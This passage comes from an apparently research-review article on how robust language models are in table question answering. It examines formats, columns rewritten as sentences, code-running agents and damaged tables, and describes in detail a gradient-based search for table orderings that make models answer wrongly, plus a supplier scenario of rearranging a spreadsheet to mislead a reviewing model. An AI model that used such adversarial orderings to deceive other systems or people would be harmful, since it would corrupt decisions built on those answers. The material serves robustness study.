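| LTEM | 81.3 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 228 | 28.9 |
| HTML | 81.2 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 392 | 29.5 |
| MultiMarkdown | 81.0 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 215 | 28.1 |
| Markdown | 81.0 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 217 | 28.5 |
| CSV | 80.8 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 149 | 26.6 |
| LaTeX | 77.7 | 2.67 | 0.38 | 227 | 29.2 |

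On the synthetic tables, five of the six formats score within half a point of each other. LaTeX scores clearly lower, and nearly all of its deficit comes from one model. By Kim and colleagues' counts for each model, Qwen3-235B scored 15 points lower with LaTeX than with LTEM, while the other four models lost between 0.2 and 1.1 points. LaTeX also had by far the highest rate of invalid answers, so some of the lost points came from badly formed output rather than from misreading the table.

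The same counts show ToRR's pattern in newer models. Between LTEM and LaTeX, 4.6% of GPT-5's answers switched between right and wrong, but its accuracy changed by only 0.8 points. Each model ran at its default temperature, so some of these switches would have occurred without a format change.

Marking merged cells explicitly made surprisingly little difference. LTEM beat ordinary Markdown by at most half a point at every level of complexity, including on tables with merged cells and nested headers. This may be partly because Kim and colleagues kept a question only if two small models both gave the expected answer, which probably removed many questions that depend on a subtle reading of the table's structure.

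On HiTab, LaTeX rose from last place to second. With only 515 questions, the gaps of less than a point between the top formats mean little. CSV's last place is more likely to be a real effect, because CSV cannot represent nested headers. For flat tables, choosing among the common formats therefore matters less than checking that a particular model can handle the chosen format. Qwen3-235B, for example, had trouble with LaTeX.

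### Turning columns into sentences

All of these formats keep the table as a grid. Real tables often also have a column of notes or descriptions, where one sentence may contain facts that another table would put in separate columns. In *Same Content, Different Representations*, Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025) built a benchmark of paired tables, RePairTQA, to measure the effect of this difference alone.

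To make each pair, GPT-4o first picks out the columns that would read naturally in a sentence, which rules out technical fields such as ID numbers, and a program chooses a random combination of them. GPT-4o then writes five sentence templates for the combination, and people correct any errors. Finally, a program fills in the values for each row, puts the sentences in a new text column and deletes the original columns. The finals table might become:

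| Year | Host | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Lisbon | Norway beat Chile 3–1. |
| 2013 | Oslo | Chile beat Ghana 2–0. |
| 2015 | Accra | Norway beat Japan 1–0. |
| 2017 | Kyoto | Ghana beat Norway 4–2. |

A person can still see that Norway won two finals. A query that filters on the Winner column now fails with an error because the column no longer exists. A query that searches the reports for "Norway" runs but returns three, since it also counts the final that Norway lost.

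Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani compared text-to-SQL systems, which here also receive a few sample values, with direct models that answer from the serialized table and with hybrid systems such as Weaver, which use SQL for some steps and a language model for others. The table gives accuracy on the original tables and then on the versions with sentences. "Text-to-SQL" is the simpler of the two systems of that kind, and a long table has at least 100 rows:

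| Questions | Number | GPT-4o, direct | Gemini 2.5 Pro, direct | Text-to-SQL | Weaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, short table | 95 | 89.5 → 90.5 | 92.6 → 88.4 | 87.4 → 62.1 | 88.4 → 91.6 |
| Lookup, short table, incomplete schema | 169 | 71.6 → 63.3 | 81.1 → 73.4 | 24.3 → 16.0 | 86.4 → 76.3 |
| Several steps, short table | 435 | 46.9 → 43.6 | 76.6 → 73.9 | 74.8 → 48.2 | 57.5 → 49.7 |
| Lookup, long table | 78 | 53.9 → 48.7 | 60.8 → 59.5 | 64.1 → 51.3 | 53.9 → 55.1 |
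| Several steps, long table | 258 | 21.3 → 20.5 | 41.3 → 34.0 | 62.6 → 38.0 | 31.8 → 29.5 |
| Several short tables | 427 | 53.4 → 50.8 | 82.4 → 78.5 | 83.4 → 34.0 | – |
| Several long tables | 166 | 19.9 → 16.9 | 35.5 → 29.5 | 71.7 → 30.7 | – |

Overall, the simpler text-to-SQL system lost 30 points and XiYan, a more elaborate one, lost 45. The direct models in the main comparison lost between 1 and 3 points, and the two hybrid systems lost 2 and 4. The text-to-SQL losses were largest on questions involving several tables, where a join may depend on a value that is now inside a sentence.

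These losses differ from a fine-tuned model's failure on a renamed header. SQL has no operation for understanding a sentence, so a system that can only write queries may fail even if its language model understands the reports. The direct models' small losses suggest that they can find most facts in either form. They have more trouble with long tables. GPT-4o answered 54.5% of questions on single short tables with clean schemas but only 28.9% on long ones, a far larger drop than any the sentences caused.

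The evidence that sentences can help is weak. Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani point out that Weaver did better on simple lookups, but its gain of 3.2 points is only three questions out of 95. On the same set, GPT-4o gained one question and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost four. A GPT-4o judge marked the answers and agreed with a human on 96 of 100 sampled cases, so its errors could be as large as some of these differences.

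The effect on text-to-SQL is much too large to come from such errors alone, but its size depends on which columns GPT-4o and the program chose to rewrite. For example, a question about the host of the 2013 final is no harder in the rewritten finals table, because Host is still a column. When the researchers varied the choice of columns, GPT-4o's accuracy stayed between 42.2% and 46.5%, and it was highest when they rewrote exactly the columns that the question needed. The percentages fit a sample of 282 questions, which would make the range about 12 answers. Text-to-SQL should be far more sensitive to this choice than a direct model, so GPT-4o's stable accuracy doesn't show that the 30-point loss would also be stable.

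Comparisons between rows are less controlled than those within a row. Questions with clean schemas come from BIRD, those with incomplete schemas from *TableEval* and those with several tables from MMQA. Text-to-SQL accuracy falls from 87.4% to 24.3% between the first two rows, but this may reflect harder questions as well as poorer column names. Text-to-SQL also did better with several short tables than with one. Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani attribute this to its ability to run joins, but joins don't make a question easier, so MMQA's questions are probably simpler in other ways. The comparisons of short with long tables and of lookups with multi-step questions are more reliable, because all the questions come from BIRD.

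The ranking of the systems also depends on the language model they use. Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani conclude that hybrids are the most accurate on tables with sentences, but they left Gemini 2.5 Pro out of the main comparison and reported its results separately. On the single-table questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 64% for the versions with sentences, compared with 53% for Weaver. Weaver might also improve with a stronger model.

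*From Textual Columns to Query Plans* (Shahbazi, Maekawa and colleagues, 2026) later removed that difference by running every method with the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, on the RePairTQA pairs, using 50 or 100 questions from each group. Every method did worse on the versions with sentences, and text-to-SQL again lost heavily. The direct model was the best of the existing methods on those versions, averaging 60%, so the hybrids' advantage did not carry over to the newer model.

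Their own system, OmniTQA, plans a series of database operations and can insert a language-model step wherever it has to extract a value from text. It averaged 74%. Shahbazi and colleagues inspected its failures and traced most of them to flaws in the benchmark, including wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions and missing data. These flaws lower the scores on both versions of a table, so they distort the absolute accuracies more than the drop in accuracy between versions.

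## Searching for the ordering that does most harm

A random shuffle shows how a system does on a typical ordering of a table, but very little about the worst one. Suppose a system answers a question about the finals table correctly for 2,879 of its 2,880 orderings. If *K* is the number of orderings, then

*average case = (1/K) × Σ score(ordering) = 99.97%*

*worst case = lowest score(ordering) = 0*

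The average case matters most to people whose tables arrive in whatever order an export produces, but the worst case matters when someone gains from a wrong answer. For example, a supplier whose spreadsheet goes to a language model for review could rearrange the columns without entering any false figures. The worst case also matters where even a rare mistake would do serious harm, although a worst-case score doesn't measure how rare the mistake is.

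In *The Power of Order*, published in May 2026, Dong and colleagues search for harmful orderings directly. They call their method Adversarial Table Permutation.

### How the search works

The search requires access to a model's internal weights. For a question *Q* about table *T*, with correct answer *A*, it looks for the row and column orders that maximise the model's loss, a number that rises as the model gives *A* a lower probability:

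*maximise loss(A | Q, P_r T P_c)*

As before, *P_r* and *P_c* are the permutation matrices that rearrange the rows and columns. Orderings are discrete, so the loss can't be maximised in the usual way, by following its gradient in small steps. Dong and colleagues therefore relax the problem by letting the entries of each matrix take any value from 0 to 1, as long as every row and column adds up to 1. Such a matrix is called doubly stochastic.

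The first three finals (2011, 2013 and 2015) are enough for an example. The search starts from positive scores, such as those on the left. Sinkhorn normalisation divides each row by its total, then each column by its total, and repeats this until all the totals are 1. These numbers are chosen so that dividing the rows by 20, 10 and 10 is enough:

```
4  14  2          0.2  0.7  0.1
5   1  4    →     0.5  0.1  0.4
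3   2  5          0.3  0.2  0.5
```

Each row on the right stands for a position in the new table, and each column for one of the original rows. The top position therefore gets a blend of 20% of the 2011 final, 70% of the 2013 final and 10% of the 2015 final. This blending is possible because the model turns words into vectors, which can be averaged. The gradient then shows which weights to raise or lower to increase the loss. Averaging position numbers isn't useful, so for those the search uses a true permutation at every step.

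A blend that confuses the model is no use by itself, because no real table corresponds to it. The search therefore subtracts a penalty for entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread:

*maximise loss − λ₁H(P_r) − λ₂H(P_c), where H(P) = −Σ p log p*

With three rows, the entropy is 3.30 if every entry is one third, 2.77 for the matrix above and 0 for a true permutation. Dong and colleagues set both λ₁ and λ₂ to 10.

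Finally, the Hungarian algorithm turns the blend into a real ordering. It picks one entry from each row and each column so that their total is as large as possible. In the example this is 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.7, and the next best choice is 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.4. The result is

```
0  1  0
1  0  0
0  0  1
```

which puts the 2013 final first, then 2011, then 2015.

Twenty steps of the search take about ten seconds per question on one A100 graphics processor. The entropy penalty helped only a little. The score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WikiTableQuestions fell to 0.22 with it and 0.24 without it. The search also works without the correct answer, since a version designed only to change the model's output as much as possible lowered the score to 0.26.

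An earlier paper, *PEARL* (2025), used a similar search to find harmful orders of the worked examples in a prompt, and reported a success rate of nearly 80% against LLaMA-3. Searching for harmful orders of a table is harder because the search has to order the rows and columns together while keeping the header on top.

### Results for open models

Dong and colleagues tested ten open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on WikiTableQuestions, TAT-QA and FeTaQA, after removing the order-sensitive questions. Gemini 2.5 scored each response from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the reference answer, without seeing the table. On 500 examples, these scores had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the average ratings of ten people. Gemini could give partial credit, so an average score of 0.46 doesn't mean 46% of the answers were right.

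The table compares the search with two random baselines, a single random ordering of rows and columns and the most harmful of 20:

| Model and dataset | Original | One random | Worst of 20 | Search, rows | Search, columns | Search, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, WikiTableQuestions | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TAT-QA | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
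| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, FeTaQA | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, WikiTableQuestions | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, TAT-QA | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, FeTaQA | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| TableLLM-8B, WikiTableQuestions | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, WikiTableQuestions | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

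(The paper's text says that Llama's TAT-QA score falls from 0.50 to 0.41 under a random ordering, but in its tables those are the FeTaQA figures.)

The search always did the most harm when it could change both orders. On WikiTableQuestions, one random ordering already accounts for 0.15 of Llama's 0.24 loss, so most of that loss occurs without a search.

Trying 20 random orderings did surprisingly little more damage than trying one, lowering Llama's score only from 0.31 to 0.29. If each ordering independently spoiled a third of the model's good answers, almost none would stay good under all 20. The same questions must therefore fail under nearly every new ordering, while the rest hold up under most of them. This suggests that the original ordering helped the model in a way that any shuffle destroys, perhaps because the rows were sorted, the columns came in a familiar sequence or the model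 had memorised the page. The inference depends on how Dong and colleagues picked the "strongest" of the 20. If they picked the ordering with the highest loss, it may not be the one with the lowest judged score.

Changing rows and columns together can also do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. On FeTaQA, the orderings found by the search lowered Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's score by 0.02 when only the rows changed, 0.05 when only the columns changed, and 0.19 when both changed. A test that shuffles only rows or only columns would miss most of this loss.

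Fine-tuning on tables gave no obvious protection. TableLLM-8B lost about half its score on WikiTableQuestions, as did Llama.

Some of the starting scores are surprisingly low. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.28 on the original WikiTableQuestions tables, while *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 62% for the same model across WikiTableQuestions and three other datasets. One of those datasets has only true-or-false answers, which must explain part of the gap. Still, the prompt may not have suited the models, and a model that already does poorly could be more sensitive to reordering.

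### GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5

The gradient search can't run on models whose weights are private. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, Dong and colleagues used random orderings, complete reversals and an evolutionary search, which keeps the most harmful orderings it has found and recombines them, with 30 queries per question:

| Model and dataset | Original | One random | Worst of 20 | Rows reversed | Columns reversed | Evolutionary search |
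|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, WikiTableQuestions | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o, TAT-QA | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o, FeTaQA | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5, WikiTableQuestions | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5, TAT-QA | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5, FeTaQA | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

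These models started with much higher scores and still lost a lot, so order sensitivity isn't just a symptom of a weak model. (Gemini 2.5 was marking its own answers here.)

However, the losses from a single random ordering are hard to reconcile with other studies. GPT-4o lost 0.17 on WikiTableQuestions and 0.28 on TAT-QA. In ToRR, which also included GPT-4o, structural changes moved overall scores by only about 0.03. ToRR reordered rows or columns but not both, which could explain some of the difference.

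Some of the shuffles may also have changed the meaning of tables in TAT-QA. In a financial report, one heading often covers several columns, and when software converts the table to plain text, the heading may appear above only the first of them. Moving the columns then separates figures from their heading. Dong and colleagues used the wording of questions to identify order-sensitive ones and found none in TAT-QA, but this method wouldn't detect tables whose meaning depends on column order.

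Random variation may also have lowered the worst-of-20 and evolutionary scores, as it can in any search that asks the same question many times.

Dong and colleagues ran the gradient search only on models with up to 14 billion parameters, so the study provides little evidence about larger open models. It provides even less about reasoning models. The two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models write out their reasoning, but they have only seven or eight billion parameters and scored just 0.15 and 0.24 on the original WikiTableQuestions tables. The study tested no agents and no models released in 2026.

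An agent whose code filters rows by value should be much harder to attack by reordering the table. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues gave newer models Python, the position of errors mattered less, but they measured whether the models found the errors, not whether the models answered correctly. Some orderings could still lead an agent to write the wrong code, and tests of models that answer directly can't rule that out.

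### Why moving columns may do more harm

Dong and colleagues found that column changes generally did more damage than row changes, even though there were far fewer column orders to search. A WikiTableQuestions table of average size in their tests has 3.6 million row orders and only 120 column orders.

They suggest that the reason is the way software writes a table out, one row at a time. When the 2013 row moves, its text moves as a block:

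```
2013 | Oslo | Chile | Ghana | 2–0
```

When the columns move, the text inside every row changes:

```
Ghana | 2013 | 2–0 | Oslo | Chile
```

The finals table has 25 cells including the header, so the text has 24 pairs of neighbouring cells. Twenty of these pairs are within a row and four span a line break. A row shuffle can break up only those four, while a column shuffle can break up all 24.

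Ma and colleagues' tests of small models provide some support for this. In very wide tables, the Qwen model found the right column only 4% of the time, not far above the 1.6% expected by chance. If models are this poor at locating columns, they may depend on columns being in their usual places. This is a guess, though, because Ma and colleagues didn't shuffle anything.

Reversing the rows barely lowered GPT-4o's score on TAT-QA, while reversing the columns lowered it by 0.18. But reversed rows are still sorted, in the opposite direction, so reversal is an unusually mild change for rows.

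FREB-TQA and *MMTU* both found that column order matters more than row order, but row order mattered more for most systems in RobuT and for the models that Bhandari and colleagues tested on WikiTableQuestions. The layout of the text is the same in all these cases, so it can't be the whole explanation. The type of question probably matters too.

### Do table embeddings survive reordering?

Another way to look for the cause is to examine the embedding, or vector, that a model computes for each cell. The embedding depends on the surrounding text, so "22" under "Played" gets a different one from "22" under "Points". If a model's representation of the table did not depend on its order, shuffling the table would change each cell's embedding very little.

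Tchuitcheu, Lu and Dooms (2026), in *Towards Platonic Representation for Table Reasoning*, made 3,791 reordered versions of 20 tables and compared the embeddings before and after. Their measure, centered kernel alignment, is 1 if the cells have the same pattern of similarities to one another in both versions, and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated. These are the averages when no row, no column, or neither kept its original place:

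| Similarity after shuffling | Rows | Columns | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| nomic-embed-text | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Column shuffles changed the embeddings more than row shuffles in every model, which fits the results of Dong and colleagues. Larger models weren't necessarily more stable, since nomic-embed-text is a small model built for document search.

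The comparison may be flawed, however, because the paper's formulas list the cells of each table in reading order without matching each cell to its own copy in the shuffled table. If the code does the same, it compares one host city with another after a row shuffle, but a host city with a score after a column shuffle. Column shuffles would then look worse even for an encoder unaffected by order. Matching each cell with its copy before the comparison would fix this.

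High similarity can also mislead. *TEmBed-T* (2026) points out that a shuffled table contains the same words as the original, so an encoder that only records which words are present will pass the test without representing any structure.

A better test adds a decoy, which is a copy of the table with the values within some columns shuffled. In *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings* (2026), an encoder has to place a reordered copy of the table closer to the original than it places the decoy. For the finals table, the decoy might give the 2013 final to Ghana and the 2017 final to Chile. The same words are in the same columns, but the facts are different. Only two of the benchmark's approaches, HyTrel and TARTE, stayed near the maximum score in all nine versions of the test.

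*TRL-Bench* (2026) links instability to learning a separate embedding for each column position. TabTransformer, which does this, was the least stable of the encoders whose row embeddings the paper compared. TabPFN's row embeddings hardly changed.

None of this shows that unstable embeddings cause wrong answers. A vector can change without affecting the output, and a model might recover the right cell from quite different vectors. Tchuitcheu and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval and reasoning still need testing on the same reordered tables.

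### What attention can and can't explain

Attention weights are the numbers that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier piece of text as it processes the next one. Dong and colleagues examined these weights in one example, which asked which of nine Australian sports competitions in a table had the largest average match attendance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correctly answered "State of Origin series", with an average of 62,202. After the search reordered the rows and swapped the last two columns, the model no longer answered correctly.

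In the model's middle layers, attention from the answer's words to the correct competition's name fell from 0.0149 to 0.0032, and attention to the attendance figure fell from 0.0082 to 0.0025. Dong and colleagues conclude that the new layout misdirected the model's search for evidence.

The drop in attention to the correct cells may be a result of the model's long, rambling answer and not the cause of it, since a model that copies out every row will also spread its attention over every row. In the failed response, the model copied out the table, including the row for the State of Origin series, with garbled names and misplaced decimal points. It then gave the maximum attendance as "62" but didn't give the competition as its answer, so it had apparently found the right figure in a damaged form.

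The other measure avoids this problem because it uses only the table in the prompt. Attention from the start of each row back to the end of the previous one rose from 0.017 to 0.026, while attention within rows barely changed. The end of one row and the start of the next have no real connection, so a model that links them could well mix up the rows, although this evidence comes from a single example.

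Bhandari and colleagues measured how much each of their five structural changes altered the entropy of the attention weights (how widely the attention spreads over the text) and how much it reduced accuracy. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WikiTableQuestions, the rank correlation between the two was 0.90.

With only five points, a correlation of 0.90 means the two rankings differ only in one swapped pair of neighbours. The published p-value of 0.037 matches a standard approximation that is unreliable for so few points. Counting all 120 possible rankings gives 0.083, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

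They also report that the correlations were highest in the middle layers. But the model has 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that compute these weights, and about 43 of them would reach a correlation of 0.90 by chance. The head they single out as especially sensitive is in the first layer. The correlation was positive in nearly all 18 combinations of models and datasets, which is more persuasive, although each combination used the same five changes.

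Even a reliable correlation between disturbed attention and lower accuracy wouldn't show that one causes the other. Transposing a table and then swapping its columns moves almost every word, which could affect attention and accuracy separately. Researchers have disagreed for years about whether attention weights explain what a model does. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) recounts how Jain and Wallace found that changing the weights often had minimal effect on a classifier's predictions, and how Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this didn't settle the matter.

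Intervening on the model is a better test than observing it. Wang, Qin and colleagues blocked all attention to the table in one quarter of a model's layers at a time. Blocking either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. Blocking the last quarter lowered it by only 6.5 points in TAMA, a Llama model fine-tuned on tables, but in Qwen models accuracy fell sharply whichever quarter was blocked.

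This shows that the models must process the table in their early layers, but not that shuffling causes errors by disrupting that processing. In the same study, the correct cell was missing from the 20 cells with the most middle-layer attention in 52.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to lookup questions. In nearly half of the wrong answers, then, the correct cell was among those 20.

A direct test would take a question that a model fails after the table is shuffled, force the model's attention onto the same cells it used in the original table, and check whether the correct answer returns. The closest existing evidence comes from TableFormer, a much older model that lacks TAPAS's row and column numbers and has almost none of TAPAS's sensitivity to order. In that family of models, at least, explicit position numbers seem to have caused much of this sensitivity.

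## Agents that analyse files, and tables with recoverable damage

An agent that answers by running code can avoid most of the trouble with order. To count Norway's wins, it might load the finals table into a pandas dataframe called df and run this line:

```
(df["Winner"] == "Norway").sum()
```

The result is 2 for all 2,880 arrangements of the table, because the code selects a column by name and checks every row. Some other changes do affect it:

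| Change to the finals table | Result of the code |
|---|---|
| Shuffled rows or columns | 2 |
| "Winner" renamed "Champion" | Error message |
| Transposed table | Error message |
| Finals of 2015 and 2017 moved to a second Excel sheet | 1 |
| Added row, labelled "simulated", for a final that Norway won | 3 |

After an error message, the agent can print the column names, find "Champion" and try again, but a wrong result of 1 or 3 gives it no reason to check. By default, pandas reads only the first sheet of a workbook, so the agent may never discover the second. Units can also cause silent mistakes. If the file gives attendance in thousands, code that sums the column still runs, but the total is a thousand times too small.

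Running code should therefore remove most of the sensitivity to order and make it easy to recover from a renamed header. It should help much less with units, with data in unexpected places, or with deciding which rows to include.

The error-finding test by Zhang, Fan and colleagues supports this for row order. Spreading out the faulty rows lowered Qwen Plus's rate of complete discovery by 13.9 points less when it could run Python than when it could not (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 20.0).

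### Twelve changes to spreadsheets and CSV files

TrustDABench, from August 2026, covers the other kinds of change as well. Shi and colleagues took questions from two datasets, AIDABench-QA (mostly Excel workbooks) and DABench (CSV files). They gave eight models a sandbox with Python and Bash, a command-line tool for working with files. The altered tables have well over 1,000 rows on average, so an agent can't easily work from the text alone. These are the 12 changes, with the number of examples from each dataset:

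| Change | Level | AIDABench-QA | DABench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle rows | L0 | 102 | 0 |
| Shuffle columns | L0 | 69 | 0 |
| Rename a header | L0 | 96 | 0 |
| Add one distractor column | L0 | 49 | 0 |
| Re-encode values | L1 | 43 | 41 |
| Convert units | L1 | 14 | 1 |
| Reshape between wide and long | L2 | 3 | 172 |
| Split into linked files | L2 | 2 | 86 |
| Regroup headers | L2 | 97 | 0 |
| Rearrange records across sheets | L2 | 64 | 0 |
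| Add two to five distractor columns | L3 | 72 | 160 |
| Add rows that are not observations | L3 | 61 | 3 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the changes that suited each question, and Kimi-K3 then edited the files under detailed rules. For example, a row shuffle had to move at least 80% of the rows, and added rows could number at most 10% of the real rows, or five in a small table. When it renamed headers, re-encoded values, converted units, or added rows or columns, Kimi-K3 also had to describe a plausible misreading and show that it would lead to a wrong answer, but it did not have to do this for shuffles.

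The attack success rates, the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, were:

| Attack success rate (%) | AIDABench-QA | DABench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.76 | 6.44 | 9.10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.27 | 9.85 | 10.56 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 15.78 | 7.56 | 11.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.90 | 7.18 | 12.04 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.42 | 9.93 | 13.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.01 | 9.44 | 13.23 |
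| Qwen3.6 27B | 21.43 | 12.16 | 16.79 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 34.93 | 39.04 | 36.99 |

With this many examples, an average near 10% has a margin of error of at least 1.7 points, so Claude Sonnet 5's lead over GLM-5.2 could be due to chance. The gap between Qwen3-30B-A3B and the rest is far too large to be due to chance.

Seven of the eight models did better on DABench than on AIDABench-QA. DABench's CSV files may be easier, but the two datasets also contain different changes. The two most harmful changes, added rows and rearrangement across sheets, make up 19% of the AIDABench-QA examples and less than 1% of the DABench examples.

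Adding rows that are not observations caused the highest failure rate in every model. Rearranging records across sheets caused the second-highest rate in seven of the eight models, although some handled it much better than others. Shuffling rows or columns and renaming headers caused comparatively few failures.

This is roughly what the finals example would predict, since the two most harmful changes let faulty code run without an error. The result for headers is more convincing than the result for shuffles. Each renamed header had to have a plausible misreading that would lead to a wrong answer, and the models still mostly found the right column. The shuffles didn't have to meet this requirement, which may be part of why they did little harm.

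Added rows may be so effective because agents often miss them when they preview a file. The standard pandas preview shows only the first five rows, and the added ones are always at the end. If the label is in a new column, the preview shows "observation" five times and no other value. Printing the column's distinct values would reveal the rest. This is a guess, since Shi and colleagues analyse failed runs in detail only for their unanswerable questions. In those runs, agents also tended to carry on once they had code that ran.

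All eight models worked on the same 64 examples of added rows, so a few ambiguous labels, such as "control", would have lowered every model's score.

Failure rates generally rose with the difficulty level the designers assigned. The rate at L3 was 2.82 times the rate at L0, but the rate at L2 was slightly lower than at L1. The mix of datasets could explain this dip too, because 61% of the L2 examples come from DABench, where most models did better, compared with 42% of the L1 examples.

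Shi and colleagues report no repeat-run baseline, so much of the apparent effect of the weakest changes, such as shuffling, could be random variation.

### Tables that are wrong as written

The damaged tables that Dutta and colleagues use are a borderline case of preserving meaning because they contain errors, whereas a file with shuffled rows or a renamed header is still correct. When the Winner column of the finals table shifts down by one row, the table becomes wrong, but a reader can still reconstruct its original meaning. A wrong answer could come from a model that missed the damage or from one that detected it but declined to alter the data.

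Their test has 506 damaged examples from 316 WikiTableQuestions tables. In 241 of them the damage is semantic, such as 57 turning into S7, and in 265 it is structural, such as a slipped column. The latest version of the study, with models accessed in May 2026, supplies each table as Markdown text, as an image, or only as a file in a code sandbox. This table gives accuracy on the original tables, then on the damaged ones, then on the damaged ones with a warning in the prompt:

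| Input | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| File only, with code | 84.0 → 64.6 → 74.5 | 88.3 → 75.1 → 83.2 |
| Text, no code | 81.4 → 60.9 → 64.2 | 88.0 → 72.5 → 76.4 |
| Text, with code | 84.0 → 65.0 → 74.1 | 87.6 → 78.9 → 84.5 |
| Image, no code | 70.4 → 58.3 → 60.2 | 85.9 → 63.1 → 68.1 |
| Image, with code | 81.6 → 65.7 → 71.7 | 87.4 → 75.5 → 84.0 |

Without a warning, the two models lost between 9 and 23 points of accuracy on damaged tables. Accuracy varied by less than a point across five repeated runs, so chance can't explain losses this large. The paper's abstract gives the models' accuracy on damaged tables as 68%, which matches the average of the ten middle figures. The highest of those figures is 78.9%.

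Access to a code sandbox raised accuracy on damaged tables in every comparison. With text input, GPT-5.4 gained 4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 gained 6, even though code hardly changed Claude's accuracy on the original tables. The gains were larger with image input, presumably because the sandbox also contained the file, so the model no longer had to read every value from the image.

Dutta and colleagues measure robustness as accuracy on the damaged tables divided by accuracy on the originals, which can hide this improvement. For GPT-5.4 with images, this ratio falls from 82.9% without code to 80.5% with it, even though the model answers more questions correctly on both kinds of table.

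Some models benefited less from code than others. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which wrote code, fell from 53.7% to 22.0% with text input, while a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model of about the same size, which reasoned only in text, fell from 74.7% to 55.3%. TableGPT2-7B, which was specially trained on tables, fell from 47.0% to 10.8% despite using code. For models that couldn't call tools themselves, the researchers ran the generated script separately, and such a script probably has little chance of recovering from an unexpected "S7" in a column of numbers.

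The type of damage made a large difference. These are the results for text input with code, first without and then with the warning:

| Damage | Examples | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread characters | 101 | 64.4 → 79.2 | 79.2 → 91.1 |
| Stray symbols | 38 | 89.5 → 94.7 | 94.7 → 94.7 |
| Labels that don't fit their values | 32 | 53.1 → 68.8 | 75.0 → 81.3 |
| Swapped decimal points and commas | 70 | 74.3 → 85.7 | 90.0 → 91.4 |
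| Column shifted down | 61 | 36.1 → 36.1 | 52.5 → 57.4 |
| Row shifted sideways | 56 | 73.2 → 91.1 | 100 → 100 |
| Merged cells, rows or columns | 95 | 56.8 → 65.3 | 67.4 → 74.7 |
| Entry split across cells | 31 | 93.6 → 90.3 | 87.1 → 93.6 |
| Footnote inside the table | 22 | 68.2 → 63.6 | 77.3 → 81.8 |

Claude Opus 4.6 repaired every row that had shifted sideways but only about half of the columns that had shifted down. A sideways shift usually puts the wrong kind of value under a header, such as a country under Year, so a model can detect it from a single row. A Winner column that has shifted down still contains only countries, so a model has to compare it with the rest of the table to detect the shift.

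Ordinary data cleaning makes this worse. An agent that drops rows with missing values will delete the 2011 final and the stray "Ghana" at the bottom, leaving a table with no gaps but the wrong winner in every row. Dutta and colleagues observe that models often discard inconsistent entries instead of repairing them.

Dutta and colleagues checked whether models were recalling WikiTableQuestions answers from memory. They searched the code-running models' logs for answers written directly into the code and found none. They also used a language model to examine 278 correct answers from the distilled DeepSeek-R1, and it found an explicit repair in about 94% of them. The researchers found unstated repairs in the remaining 17. Written reasoning isn't a perfect record of how a model reached its answer, but these checks make recall an unlikely explanation for most of the successes.

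### Warnings and fine-tuning

The warning told models to correct any structural or semantic inconsistencies before starting the analysis. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 6 to 10 points when they could run code and by 2 to 5 points when they couldn't. The gain may have been larger with code because a program can repair a whole column and then calculate from the result, while a model without code has to keep track of every corrected value.

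The gains show that the models could repair some damage they had ignored or mishandled by default. GPT-5.4 did not improve on tables with shifted columns, getting 36.1% right with or without the warning. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on these tables when it had only the file and no preview in the prompt, rising from 57.4% to 70.5%. Each of these figures has a margin of error of about 12 points because there were only 61 examples.

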